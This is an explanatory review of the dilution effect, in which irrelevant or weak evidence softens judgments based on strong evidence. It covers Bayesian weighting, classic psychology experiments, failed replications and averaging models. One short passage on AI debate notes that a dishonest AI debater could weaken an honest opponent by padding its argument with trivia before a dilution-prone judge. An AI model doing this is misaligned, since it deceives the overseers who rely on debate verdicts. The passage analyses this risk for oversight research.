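# When weak evidence dilutes strong evidence, in people and in language models

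## What dilution means and when a judgment should stay firm

The dilution effect occurs when someone draws a fairly extreme conclusion from strong evidence, then moderates it after learning something irrelevant or only slightly relevant, even though the strong evidence is as good as before. Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1970s. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people increasingly ask AI systems to weigh evidence and judge arguments.

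If a university student named Robert studies three hours a week, most people who had to predict his grades would put them well below average. People tend to predict grades closer to average when they also read that Robert plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, calls himself cheerful, and has friends who regard him as honest, though none of this seems to bear on his grades. The example comes from *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), which took its design from earlier studies of how people judge others.

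The softer forecast looks like a mistake, but to say so with confidence we need an exact definition of "irrelevant", which we can take from probability theory.

### Likelihood ratios

A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the hypothesis is false)

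Information is diagnostic if its ratio differs from 1. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Weak evidence has a ratio only slightly above 1. Nondiagnostic information has a ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change belief in the hypothesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses matters, not how high either probability is. Suppose 95% of failing students and 95% of excellent students have friends who think them honest. This detail is then almost certainly true of Robert, but it is no evidence about his grades. A rare detail can be strong evidence if it is much rarer in one group than in the other.

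*Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), a column by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo on New Hampshire Public Radio's site, has a good example of evidence that is weak but not worthless. One bag holds 45 caramels and 55 red candies, and an identical-looking bag holds 55 caramels and 45 green ones. You have forgotten which is which, so you pick a bag and draw one candy. A red or green candy identifies the bag, since each colour occurs in only one. A caramel has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.22, in favour of the second bag, so drawing one raises the probability that you are holding that bag from 50% to 55%.

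Evidence can also have a ratio of 1 without being trivia like Robert's tennis. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) discusses a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time when spun. Each spin is diagnostic, but five heads and five tails together are not, because each tail cancels a head and both kinds of coin produce that split equally often. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the coin favoured heads should still be 90% sure afterwards, even though a sample that is half heads can feel like evidence that the chances are about even. With six heads out of ten, the ratio is 2.25, and the 90% should become 95%.

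### Bayes' rule, in odds and in logarithms

Bayes' rule is the theorem that states how far a belief should move. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

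The strength of a piece of evidence is therefore different from the probability that results from it. In the encyclopedia's example, a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Learning that this person was 75 or older is strong evidence for death within the year, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but it raises the probability to only 8.2%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

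log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + log of the likelihood ratio

On this scale, each item of evidence has a fixed weight, which is positive if it supports the hypothesis, negative if it opposes it, and zero if it is nondiagnostic. Alan Turing used such weights while breaking codes in the Second World War. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, writes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing named the unit the ban after Banbury, where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban, called a deciban, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.26. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

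In the benchmark case, someone starts at 50% and receives strong evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. They then receive one more item, which is either irrelevant (a ratio of 1) or weakly supportive (a ratio of 1.2).

| Evidence so far | Odds | Log-odds in decibans | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Strong item | 9 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Strong item and irrelevant item | 9 × 1 = 9 | 9.5 | 90% |
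| Strong item and weak item | 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 | 10.3 | 91.5% |

The weak item adds 0.8 of a deciban whatever the starting probability, but the same addition changes a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100%. Alone, the weak item would raise a probability of 50% to 54.5%, a gain of four and a half points. After the strong item, it adds only one and a half. A person who overlooks so small a change and stays at 90% has made only a small error. However, about twelve weak items, each with a ratio of 1.2 and independent of the rest, weigh as much as the single strong item.

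Suppose the person's confidence drops from 90% to 80% after hearing the irrelevant fact. The odds have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1, so the person has treated a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1 as though its ratio were 4/9, or more than two to one against the hypothesis. Insensitivity to small differences cannot explain this drop, because an insensitive person would stay at 90%.

### What could justify a fall

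The arithmetic in the table assumes that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent given that the hypothesis is true, and also independent given that it is false. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states that ratios multiply, and their logarithms add, under this condition. When the condition fails, the second item's ratio has to be calculated with the first item already known, and it can be quite different from the ratio the second item has alone.

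Suppose a witness picks the defendant out of a line-up, and it then emerges that she had seen his photograph in a newspaper the day before. On its own, this fact is neutral, because she was as likely to have seen the photograph if he was innocent as if he was guilty. But it weakens the identification, because she might have recognized him from the photograph even if he was innocent. Becoming less confident in his guilt is therefore reasonable and not a bias.

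Robert's tennis could in principle work the same way, though it takes some effort to see how. A grade average can take many values, so a fact that is equally common among the best and worst students might still be more common among the middling ones. It would then be evidence that his grades are middling. A detail is irrelevant to this kind of forecast only if it is equally likely at every level of grades.

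The source of the information can also matter. A fact that somebody chose to mention may reveal something about the facts they left out, whereas nobody chooses which candy comes out of a bag. In ordinary life, people seldom know the ratios either. The reader has no figure for "studies three hours a week", so it is hard to prove that any particular forecast about Robert is wrong. Tetlock and Boettger accept this. They regard dilution as a clear error in tasks with marbles and urns, where a correct answer exists, but consider it harder to say whether dilution is an error elsewhere.

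If none of these explanations applies, the fall is an error. A common suspicion is that people average the items when they should add them, so a weak item drags down a strong one. Good lists a theorem of Turing's by which the expected weight of new evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant, in which case it is zero. Good concludes that looking at new evidence can never be wrong in expectation if looking is free. This holds for an ideal reasoner, but someone prone to dilution can be better off without the evidence.

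### Patterns that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "dilution" for two situations. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, cover both in one definition, in which adding null or weakly positive evidence to strong positive evidence lowers belief in the hypothesis. The judgment should stay at 90% after an irrelevant fact but rise to 91.5% after a weak supporting fact, so a fall in the second case is in the wrong direction. Dilution by weak support is also harder to excuse by saying that the person misjudged the fact's relevance. Someone who agrees that a fact favours the hypothesis but believes the hypothesis less after hearing it has contradicted themselves, unless one of the justifications above applies. Benjamin and colleagues call this kind of dilution the "extreme moderation effect".

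The weak evidence effect differs from dilution in that a weak argument for a claim, given alone, lowers belief in the claim. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, illustrate it with a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, after which the juror thinks the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. The prosecutor has presented no strong evidence for the witness to dilute. Dilution also pulls an extreme judgment towards the neutral point, while a juror who starts undecided and then leans towards acquittal has moved away from it. Averaging could not produce that shift, since the mean of an undecided starting point and a mildly incriminating item lies between the two. The juror may be right, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would presumably have used it.

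The border between dilution and the weak evidence effect is less clear in practice. Brown University (2011) describes a question about whether hybrid and electric cars will make up a fifth of the American fleet by 2025, asked with or without a mention of a bill that offers buyers a $250 tax credit. The credit is the only argument given, so a lower forecast from those who read about it counts as a weak evidence effect. But readers who get no argument can think of better reasons of their own, and the credit may crowd those out. Researchers also apply the labels inconsistently. Hotaling and colleagues list McKenzie, Lee and Chen's *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) among the demonstrations of dilution, while Barnett and colleagues cite it for the weak evidence effect. It concerns disputes in which a weak case for one side follows a case for the other, which does not quite fit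 either label.

Dilution is the difference between a judgment made with the added item and one made without it, however far either is from the right answer. This makes it separate from under-reaction to strong evidence. A person who receives evidence with a ratio of 9 and moves from 50% to only 75% has already under-reacted, but if they then hear about the tennis and stay at 75%, there is no dilution. Someone else might jump to 95% on the strong evidence and then drop to 90% after hearing about the tennis, which is dilution even though 90% is the correct answer.

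Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people commonly infer too little from strong evidence and too much from weak evidence. They reason that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but only roughly how strong it is, and so treat most news as moderately strong. By itself, this habit would make weak supporting evidence raise a judgment too much, say from 90% to 94%, which is the opposite of dilution. Overinference from weak evidence and dilution can both occur in the same person, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

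### Language models as judges

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To use one as a judge, someone gives it a question, the competing answers or arguments, and instructions for deciding between them. The model then produces a verdict, a score or a probability, but nothing guarantees that this output follows Bayes' rule.

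Dilution matters most to people who hope to oversee AI through argument. AI systems are taking on work that few humans can check directly. In one proposed method, called debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The method depends on the judge's verdicts following the strength of the arguments. If the judge is prone to dilution, an honest debater would do better to leave out minor points even when they are true and relevant, and a dishonest debater could weaken an opponent's strong argument by surrounding it with trivia. A judge swayed by the number of arguments would have the opposite weakness, and the debater with the longest list would win.

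## Judging people from relevant and irrelevant facts

The description of Robert belongs to a line of experiments that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley began in 1981. Their studies showed that irrelevant facts make people's judgments of each other less extreme. Troutman and Shanteau had reported a similar effect four years earlier in a task that didn't involve judging people.

Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, describe one of these studies, in which participants predicted how strong an electric shock a student could withstand. They expected an engineering student to tolerate more than a music student, but the gap shrank when they also learned something irrelevant, such as that the student was Catholic. The original evidence is a stereotype and probably a poor guide to shock tolerance, but the predictions can show dilution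 even if they are inaccurate.

The grade predictions came from the same paper and from Zukier's 1982 follow-up. People who knew only that a student worked either 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about the student's grades. They moderated these conclusions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned facts such as how many plants the student kept.

The researchers could not look up the likelihood ratio of a fact such as keeping plants, so they relied on other people's opinions. Before the experiment, a separate group of raters marked each fact in a long list with a plus if it suggested high grades, a minus if it suggested low grades, and a zero if it was of no use. "Nondiagnostic" in these studies therefore means that most raters wrote a zero, which is a looser standard than a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Zukier also checked that the facts still seemed useless when raters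 saw them together. This was sensible because a night job and a timetable full of early classes might each seem neutral alone but together suggest a tired student.

### The similarity account

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained their results with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky had described in 1973. Someone who uses it judges how closely a person resembles each possible outcome and predicts the closest match, instead of working out how probable each outcome is.

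In Robert's case, the reader has a picture of the typical failing student, and this picture includes very little studying. A Robert who studies three hours a week, and about whom the reader knows nothing else, fits it well. Tennis, cheerfulness and honesty are not in the picture. They do not contradict it either, but they are features that Robert has and the typical failing student lacks. In a theory of similarity that Tversky published in 1977, shared features increase the resemblance between two things and unshared features reduce it. A simplified version is:

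similarity = a × (number of shared features) − b × (number of unshared features)

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and b is 0.1. If we know only Robert's study hours, his similarity to the failing student is 1. Adding four irrelevant details reduces it to 0.6. He now looks less like a failing student but no more like an excellent one, so a more ordinary grade seems the better guess.

An irrelevant detail leaves the log-odds unchanged under Bayes' rule but lowers similarity in the similarity formula. A detail about tennis makes a student who works 31 hours a week less similar to the typical excellent student, so it should lower a high prediction. The same detail should raise a low prediction by making a student less similar to the typical poor student.

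### When people expect to justify their judgment

In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to explain their views to someone else, a condition psychologists call accountability, relied less on first impressions when judging a legal case and had more realistic confidence in their predictions. These results gave some reason to hope that thinking harder would also help people resist irrelevant facts. Tetlock and Boettger suspected it would not, because the extra thought might go into the irrelevant facts.

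Their 160 undergraduates predicted Robert's grade average and also judged how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Some students read incriminating facts: he was sexually aroused by violent sadomasochistic fantasies and had a serious drinking problem. Others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a neighbourhood school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110, a back injury from a skiing accident and a liking for jokes.

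The study had two groups besides those given diagnostic facts alone or with irrelevant facts added. One group received further facts that pointed the same way as the originals. For example, students told that Robert studied three hours a week also learned that he found most of his courses boring. The other group received facts that pointed the opposite way. Half the students in each group expected a tape-recorded interview afterwards about how they had used the information. The experimenter assured the other half that nobody could trace their answers to them.

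The experimenter told the students to predict a grade average of 3.0, about the average at Berkeley, if they had nothing useful to go on. For David, the equivalent answer was 6 on a scale from 1 to 11, which meant he was no more or less likely than anyone else to be an abuser.

Tetlock and Boettger checked more carefully than earlier researchers that their irrelevant facts were irrelevant. In their main pretest, 45 students rated 50 facts about grades and 54 about child abuse, and a fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of them called it useless. Another 15 students then confirmed that the chosen facts were also useless in combination. A third pretest checked whether people see a detail like tennis as evidence of middling grades. It gave 40 students the option of classifying each fact as a sign of an average outcome, and more than 80% of them still called the irrelevant facts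 useless. For 15 of the 50 facts on the list, more than half of the students did choose "average", so they were not simply reluctant to use that label.

In the pretests, the 15 students judged the irrelevant facts together, but without the number of hours Robert studied. One of these facts could therefore still have changed the meaning of the study hours, as the newspaper photograph did with the witness's identification. But it is hard to see how this would explain the results. If Robert himself reported his three hours, learning that he is honest should make the figure more believable and the prediction more extreme.

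The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and the neutral answer, combining the high and low versions of each description. A larger number means more extreme predictions.

| Facts the students read | Grades, no interview expected | Grades, interview expected | Child abuse, no interview expected | Child abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
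| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With facts pointing the opposite way | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With more facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Among students who expected no interview, the irrelevant facts removed 45% of the distance for grades and 38% for child abuse. The 45% reduction corresponds to raising the predicted grade of a student who works three hours a week from 2.4 to roughly 2.7. Among students who expected an interview, the irrelevant facts removed 82% of the distance in both tasks. High and low predictions moved towards the middle by similar amounts, as the similarity account implies.

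The prospect of an interview seems to have made students respond more to whatever they read. Students who expected an interview were no more moderate than the others when they had only diagnostic facts, and they were more extreme when they had extra supporting facts. For child abuse, their predictions with the supporting facts were 3.65 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 2.65 for students who expected no interview. These results count against caution as a simpler explanation for the larger effect. Someone who has to defend a prediction might stay near the middle to avoid looking foolish, but general caution would have made these predictions more moderate too.

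Expecting an interview did not make students better at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In the grade task, the predictions of students who expected one were 0.11 from the average after they read irrelevant facts and 0.075 after they read facts that pointed the opposite way. They treated Robert's social life almost like evidence against his study habits.

Before making a prediction, each student spent five minutes writing down thoughts about the person. These notes suggest how the students used the irrelevant facts. One student thought Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and that this would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed that he was superficial. A third inferred from his tennis that he was energetic and would do well.

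Such readings are easier to reconcile with the pretests than they seem. If a fifth of raters find some use in any given fact, and their judgments of different facts are independent, 59% of readers will find some use in at least one of four facts. However, if some readers take the tennis as a good sign and others as a bad one, their errors should largely cancel in the average. For dilution to occur, people who find meaning in the tennis must also give less weight to the hours of study.

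Two coders scored the notes from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many interpretations a student considered and how far the student connected them. Among students who read irrelevant facts, those with more complex notes made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks. Among students who read extra supporting facts, those with more complex notes tended to make more extreme predictions, but this relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Tetlock and Boettger thought complex thinking was probably part of why accountability increased dilution, but they found at most moderate statistical support for this. Complexity also explained little of the dilution among students who expected no interview.

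### Which irrelevant facts dilute

Tetlock and Boettger guessed that dilution would disappear if the added information were absurdly remote, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter, because nobody could connect it to Robert's grades. Hilton and Fein had tested a milder version of this idea in 1989. They called a fact pseudorelevant if it is useless for the judgment at hand but useful for many other judgments about people, and distinguished such facts from clearly irrelevant ones, which are useful for almost no judgment. For example, knowing about someone's relationship with their parents is little help in judging how health-conscious they are, but it would help with many other questions about them. Knowing that they bought a notebook before their first class would help with hardly any. In three studies, pseudorelevant facts consistently diluted stereotypes, while clearly irrelevant facts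 had very little effect.

The similarity account can accommodate this, because a person's relationship with their parents is a more substantial feature than a notebook and makes them more of an individual. But neither this study nor the earlier ones had measured whether irrelevant facts make a person seem less typical. Fein and Hilton therefore gave Democrats and Republicans either pseudorelevant or clearly irrelevant facts about a candidate from one of the two parties, then asked whether they would vote for him. The pseudorelevant facts made the candidate seem less representative of his party and weakened the link between voters' opinion of the party and whether they would vote for him. The more a fact affected how typical the candidate seemed, the more it tended to affect the vote.

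Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, reasoned that if irrelevant facts weaken a prediction by making someone seem less typical of a category, irrelevant facts that make the person seem more typical should strengthen it. A love of model aeroplanes might have no bearing on whether an engineering student can stand electric shocks, yet it might raise the prediction by making the student seem more like an engineer. In two experiments, they found that irrelevant facts could weaken a prediction, strengthen it or have no effect, depending on how typical the facts were of the category. They concluded that the 1981 experiments produced dilution because the irrelevant facts in them happened to fit their categories badly.

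This finding makes it harder to call every case of dilution an error. Category membership is often a rough guide to the qualities that matter, and a member who is visibly unlike the others might also lack those qualities. A sensible judge could therefore rely less on the category when judging unusual members. But this defence works only if visibly typical members are more likely to have the quality in question. That is more plausible for a party's candidate, whose views may differ from the party's, than for Fein and Hilton's example of a doctor who is unusually tall and completely bald.

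In a Chinese-language study, 78 participants read either diagnostic facts alone or the same facts with one of four kinds of irrelevant information, which varied in how typical it was and how useful it would be for other judgments. Three of the four kinds diluted the judgment. The exception was information that was both atypical and useless for other judgments. In line with Hilton and Fein, information that was useful for other judgments diluted this one whether or not it was typical. But typical information also diluted the judgment whether or not it was useful for others, and according to Peters and Rothbart it should have been the least likely to do so. With about 16 people per group, this disagreement could be due to chance. It could also be due to the particular facts used in each study, since many different details count as "typical".

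### Attempts to remove the effect

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) tested whether telling people to distinguish useful facts from useless ones reduces dilution. In three experiments with 259 people in total, it did not, which suggests that dilution doesn't happen just because people fail to notice which facts are useless. Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the useless facts before making their judgment.

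Kemmelmeier took this as evidence that dilution comes from how people perceive the person described, not from assuming that an experimenter would mention only relevant facts. Someone who has just marked a fact as useless should no longer assume that it is relevant. The result fits the similarity account, in which Robert's tennis makes him look less like a failing student even to a reader who knows that tennis has nothing to do with grades. But the experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest benefit from sorting. The success of removal is also weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem, because people who have removed the useless facts are left with the same evidence as people who never saw them. In practice, it still suggests that someone other than the judge should remove irrelevant material beforehand.

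A second experiment in the Chinese-language study compared different ways of thinking about the evidence. Some participants had the goal of considering the opposite conclusion, while others aimed to be unbiased, expected to explain themselves to others, or had no particular goal. Two more groups thought about the case in relation to their values or to the impression they would make. Only considering the opposite eliminated dilution. Expecting to explain oneself did not help, which agrees with Tetlock and Boettger. Trying to be unbiased did not help either, which suggests that intending to judge fairly is not enough to prevent dilution.

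It is less obvious why considering the opposite should work. Imagining reasons why Robert might get good grades would normally make someone less sure that he will fail, and dilution already has that effect. The researchers proposed that the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their judgment. But dilution would also disappear if considering the opposite made people who saw only the relevant facts more moderate. In that case, the exercise would have weakened everyone's response to the strong evidence without making anyone better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

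### A large study that found no dilution

By 2020 many researchers regarded the dilution effect as settled. Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in a review of research on hiring titled *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, wrote that laboratory, field and observational studies had shown the effect to be robust. They warned employers about it, noting that 70% of people who make hiring decisions look at candidates' social media, which is full of facts irrelevant to the job.

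Some of the evidence that Dalal and colleagues cite shows discrimination rather than dilution. In one study, people rated a female candidate for a technology job as less skilled than a male one. This is a misuse of irrelevant information, but it pushes judgments of women in one direction, whereas dilution pulls any extreme judgment towards the middle, and an employer could do either without the other. Dalal and colleagues also describe the undiluted predictions about Robert as more accurate, but Robert is fictional, so there are no real grades to compare them with.

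In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) ran a much more demanding test of the original finding, giving 796 people the grade task. Participants read diagnostic information that suggested either high or low grades, with or without irrelevant details such as the student describing himself as cheerful. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They also used a range of descriptions so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one. They found no evidence of dilution and concluded that the effect is less robust than others had claimed.

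Highhouse and colleagues' failure to find this effect is unlikely to be bad luck. Among students who expected no interview, Tetlock and Boettger compared two groups of 20. Their test statistics imply that irrelevant facts moved predictions by about 1.1 standard deviations for grades and 0.7 for child abuse, both large effects by the standards of psychology. If Highhouse and colleagues split their participants evenly, they had about 400 in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five. They would almost certainly have detected an effect several times that size if it had been present in their task.

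Small samples are a better explanation, because they tend to exaggerate effects. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect is 0.2, most experiments of this size will find nothing significant, and any significant result will overstate the effect at least threefold. Since journals have long preferred significant results, the early literature could show a consistently large effect even if the true one was small. The whole literature is harder to explain this way, because several research groups found dilution with different materials, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

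The choice of irrelevant facts may also have contributed. If Peters and Rothbart are right that some facts dilute a prediction while others strengthen it, these effects could average to zero in a study that samples many facts. That would still count against the claim that irrelevant information generally dilutes predictions. The choice of facts is also only a partial explanation, because the cheerful student appears in both the older and the newer materials.

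Alternatively, the later participants may have thought less about the descriptions, and so been less likely to invent meanings for the irrelevant details. The larger dilution among students who expected an interview gives this some support. But students who expected no interview also showed clear dilution, and that dilution had little to do with how complex their thinking was.

The finding about accountability deserves more doubt than its reputation suggests. It concerns a difference between two differences, which takes many more people to measure than a single difference, and Tetlock and Boettger used groups of 20. If accountability had no effect on dilution, results at least as large as theirs would arise by chance about 2% of the time in the grades task and 4% in the child abuse task. The same 160 students did both tasks, so the agreement between the two results is less reassuring than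 it would be if different people had done each task.

The evidence for dilution is better in moral judgments. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants evaluated the character of someone who had behaved well or badly. Their evaluations were less extreme when the description also contained irrelevant facts. The effect was more robust for bad characters than for good ones, and the studies ruled out the explanation that the extra details made the person seem more human. The studies averaged more than 600 participants each, so the results are much less likely to be flukes of small samples.

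The moral studies do not support the grade-prediction result, because they concern a different kind of judgment. Study hours give a reader a fairly definite reason to expect certain grades, but a judgment of character has no obvious scale, and people may base it on a general impression to which every detail contributes. That would fit the similarity account and explain why dilution persisted in the moral studies but not in the grade predictions. A proper test would have to give both tasks to the same participants.

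## How people combine evidence when the odds are known

Tetlock and Boettger had to rely on raters' opinions that Robert's tennis has no bearing on his grades. Experiments with coloured beads avoid this problem. If people know how many beads of each colour are in each box, those numbers determine the likelihood ratio of every draw. Experimenters therefore know which draws are uninformative and can compare every judgment with a correct answer.

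### Beads from one of two boxes

In an experiment Shanteau published in 1975, one box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each back before drawing the next. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that they came from the mostly white box. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives the average answers for one sequence.

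| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| White, white, white, red | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| White, white, white, red, white, red | 84.5% | 60.6% |

Two white beads have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 84.5%. Each later pair has one red and one white bead, which cancel out, so the probability should stay at 84.5%.

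The participants under-reacted to the first two beads, so their first judgments were already too close to 50%. They then saw four more beads that together carried no information, and their judgments moved 45% of the way back to 50%. This dilution took the judgments further from the right answer.

The sequence has a weakness as a test, because both mixed pairs ended with a red bead. Someone who gave too much weight to the latest bead would have lowered their estimate each time, even without a general tendency to let neutral evidence weaken strong evidence.

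Later bead studies have produced conflicting results. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that neutral samples moved judgments towards 50%. But LaBella and Koehler (2004), using a similar task, found that people who revised their beliefs one sample at a time largely ignored neutral evidence. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) point out that the experimenters in both studies chose the sequences in advance, whereas the likelihood ratios are correct only if the draws are random. Participants who suspected that the sequences had been chosen had less reason to trust the stated odds.

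### Averaging and adding

The usual explanation for the bead results is that people average. Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people form impressions from several pieces of information, found that averaging described many kinds of judgment. In the version that Shanteau applied to beads, each item has a value *s*, which is the judgment it points to, and a weight *w*, which is how much it counts:

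judgment = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

The term w₀s₀ represents the person's initial impression before seeing any evidence, which is normally neutral. Suppose this impression has a value of 50 and a weight of 1, and a strong item has a value of 90 and a weight of 2. The judgment is then (50 + 180) ÷ 3, or 76.7. Adding a weak supporting item with a value of 60 and a weight of 1 lowers the judgment to (50 + 180 + 60) ÷ 4, or 72.5.

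The table compares averaging with adding log-odds, which is the correct method for independent evidence. In the adding method, an item's value is the probability that the item alone would justify, starting from 50%. The strong item therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the weak item 1.5.

| Evidence | Averaging | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Strong item | 76.7 | 90% |
| Strong item and irrelevant item (value 50, weight 1) | 70 | 90% |
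| Strong item and weak item | 72.5 | 93.1% |
| Two strong items | 82 | 98.8% |

When people average evidence, a new item raises their judgment only if its value is higher than the current judgment, whether or not the item supports the hypothesis. An item worth 60 therefore lowers a judgment of 76.7 and raises a judgment of 55.

A second strong item helps under either rule. Under averaging, it helps because it reduces the initial impression's share of the total weight. To tell the rules apart, researchers therefore need to add weaker evidence rather than more evidence of the same strength.

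Averaging also limits how far a large amount of weak evidence can move a judgment. Twelve of the weak items, without the strong one, bring the average to 59.2%, and no number of them could raise it above 60%. If the items are independent, adding them instead gives 99.2%.

Averaging fits Shanteau's results well. Suppose the first two white beads point to 100, each mixed pair points to 50, and the initial impression has 1.6 times the weight of a pair. The formula then gives 69.2, 63.9 and 60.9, all within 0.3 of the actual judgments.

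People may have this habit because averaging is the right way to combine estimates of a quantity. If one thermometer reads 90 degrees and another reads 60, the temperature is probably somewhere in between. Birnbaum (1976) found that when people predicted a quantity from two cues, their predictions fitted an averaging rule that gave more reliable cues more weight. The weights were shares of a fixed total, so the more reliable one cue was, the less the other affected the prediction. Averaging is a mistake when people judge the probability of a hypothesis, because two pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than either does alone.

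### When weaker support follows stronger support

People's responses to mixed pairs of beads show how they treat neutral evidence. In *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, Lopes (1981) tested the more revealing case, in which the second piece of evidence is weaker than the first but supports the same conclusion.

In one of two experiments, 39 students imagined they were machinists inspecting milling machines. One kind of faulty machine made 75% of its parts too large, and the other made 75% too small. The students saw ten parts from a machine, rated which fault it had, then saw ten more parts from the same machine and revised their rating.

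When the second sample supported the same fault more strongly than the first, 92% of the revisions went in the right direction, compared with only 25% when it supported the fault less strongly. The other experiment, with 41 students and a slightly different choice of machines, produced the same pattern, with 86–92% of revisions going in the right direction when the second sample was stronger and 29–35% when it was weaker.

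The weaker samples were still good evidence. Each large part is three times as likely to come from a machine that makes large parts, so a sample of six large and four small has a likelihood ratio of 3², or 9, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 90%. But most students became less sure after such a sample if they had just seen a more lopsided one.

Lopes proposed that people compare each new item with their current judgment and move part of the way towards it. This has the same effect as averaging, though she doubted that anyone was calculating an average. In her account, people never compare the two items directly, so they can fail to notice which is stronger. For example, students rated how likely it was that a machine made large parts, with 1 meaning certainty. When they saw one large part and nine small, then eight large and two small, their average rating was 0.59. When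 they saw the same samples in the opposite order, it was 0.28. The correct answer is 0.1 in either order, because the two samples together contain nine large parts and eleven small ones.

The students may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked, by estimating what proportion of the machine's parts were large. Their first ratings were close to the share of large parts in the sample: 0.91 for nine out of ten, 0.82 for eight and 0.74 for seven. The labels at the ends of the scale, which mentioned 75% small and 75% large, could have encouraged this. Someone estimating a proportion is right to lower it from 90% after seeing a sample with 60% large parts. Shanteau's participants might also have been estimating a proportion, since the share of white beads fell from 100% to 75% and then to 67%. This would make the bead tasks a poorer guide to how people weigh evidence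 that doesn't come as proportions, such as testimony.

If people average evidence better than they accumulate it, one remedy is to ask them for an average and calculate the total from that. Lopes describes a study in which some participants rated how certain the samples made them on average, while others rated their total certainty. The totals that the researchers calculated from the average ratings were slightly too extreme, but they were closer to the correct answers than the totals that participants judged themselves.

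Another explanation for the falling judgments is that people give too little weight to their existing belief each time they receive a new sample. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* reports this pattern in a bead task that paid people for accuracy. The researchers suggest that people may hold the existing belief imprecisely. In that case, even a neutral sample weakens a belief, because it prompts an update. If each mixed pair in Shanteau's experiment had shrunk the log-odds by 27%, the average judgments would have fallen from 69.3% to 64.4% and then 60.7%, which fits the results nearly as well as averaging does.

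Three averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the explanations predict different responses to a long run of weak evidence. If people's beliefs fade but people still add new evidence to them, several weak items can make them more confident than one would. If people average the evidence, several weak items can never make them more confident than a single item would.

### Evidence in pictures

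Asking people to make choices instead of estimating probabilities avoids the confusion over proportions. Hotaling and colleagues did this by blending photographs of the faces of two men, the heads of the fictional Jones and Smith families, and asking 19 students which man each blend looked more like.

The top and bottom halves of a face could contain different amounts of each man, so each half was a separate piece of evidence. The researchers first adjusted the blends for each student to find weak, medium and strong versions of each half. Students then saw some halves alone and others as part of a whole face. In half the whole faces, the parts lined up normally. In the rest, the researchers shifted one part sideways, expecting this to force students to judge the parts separately and combine them deliberately.

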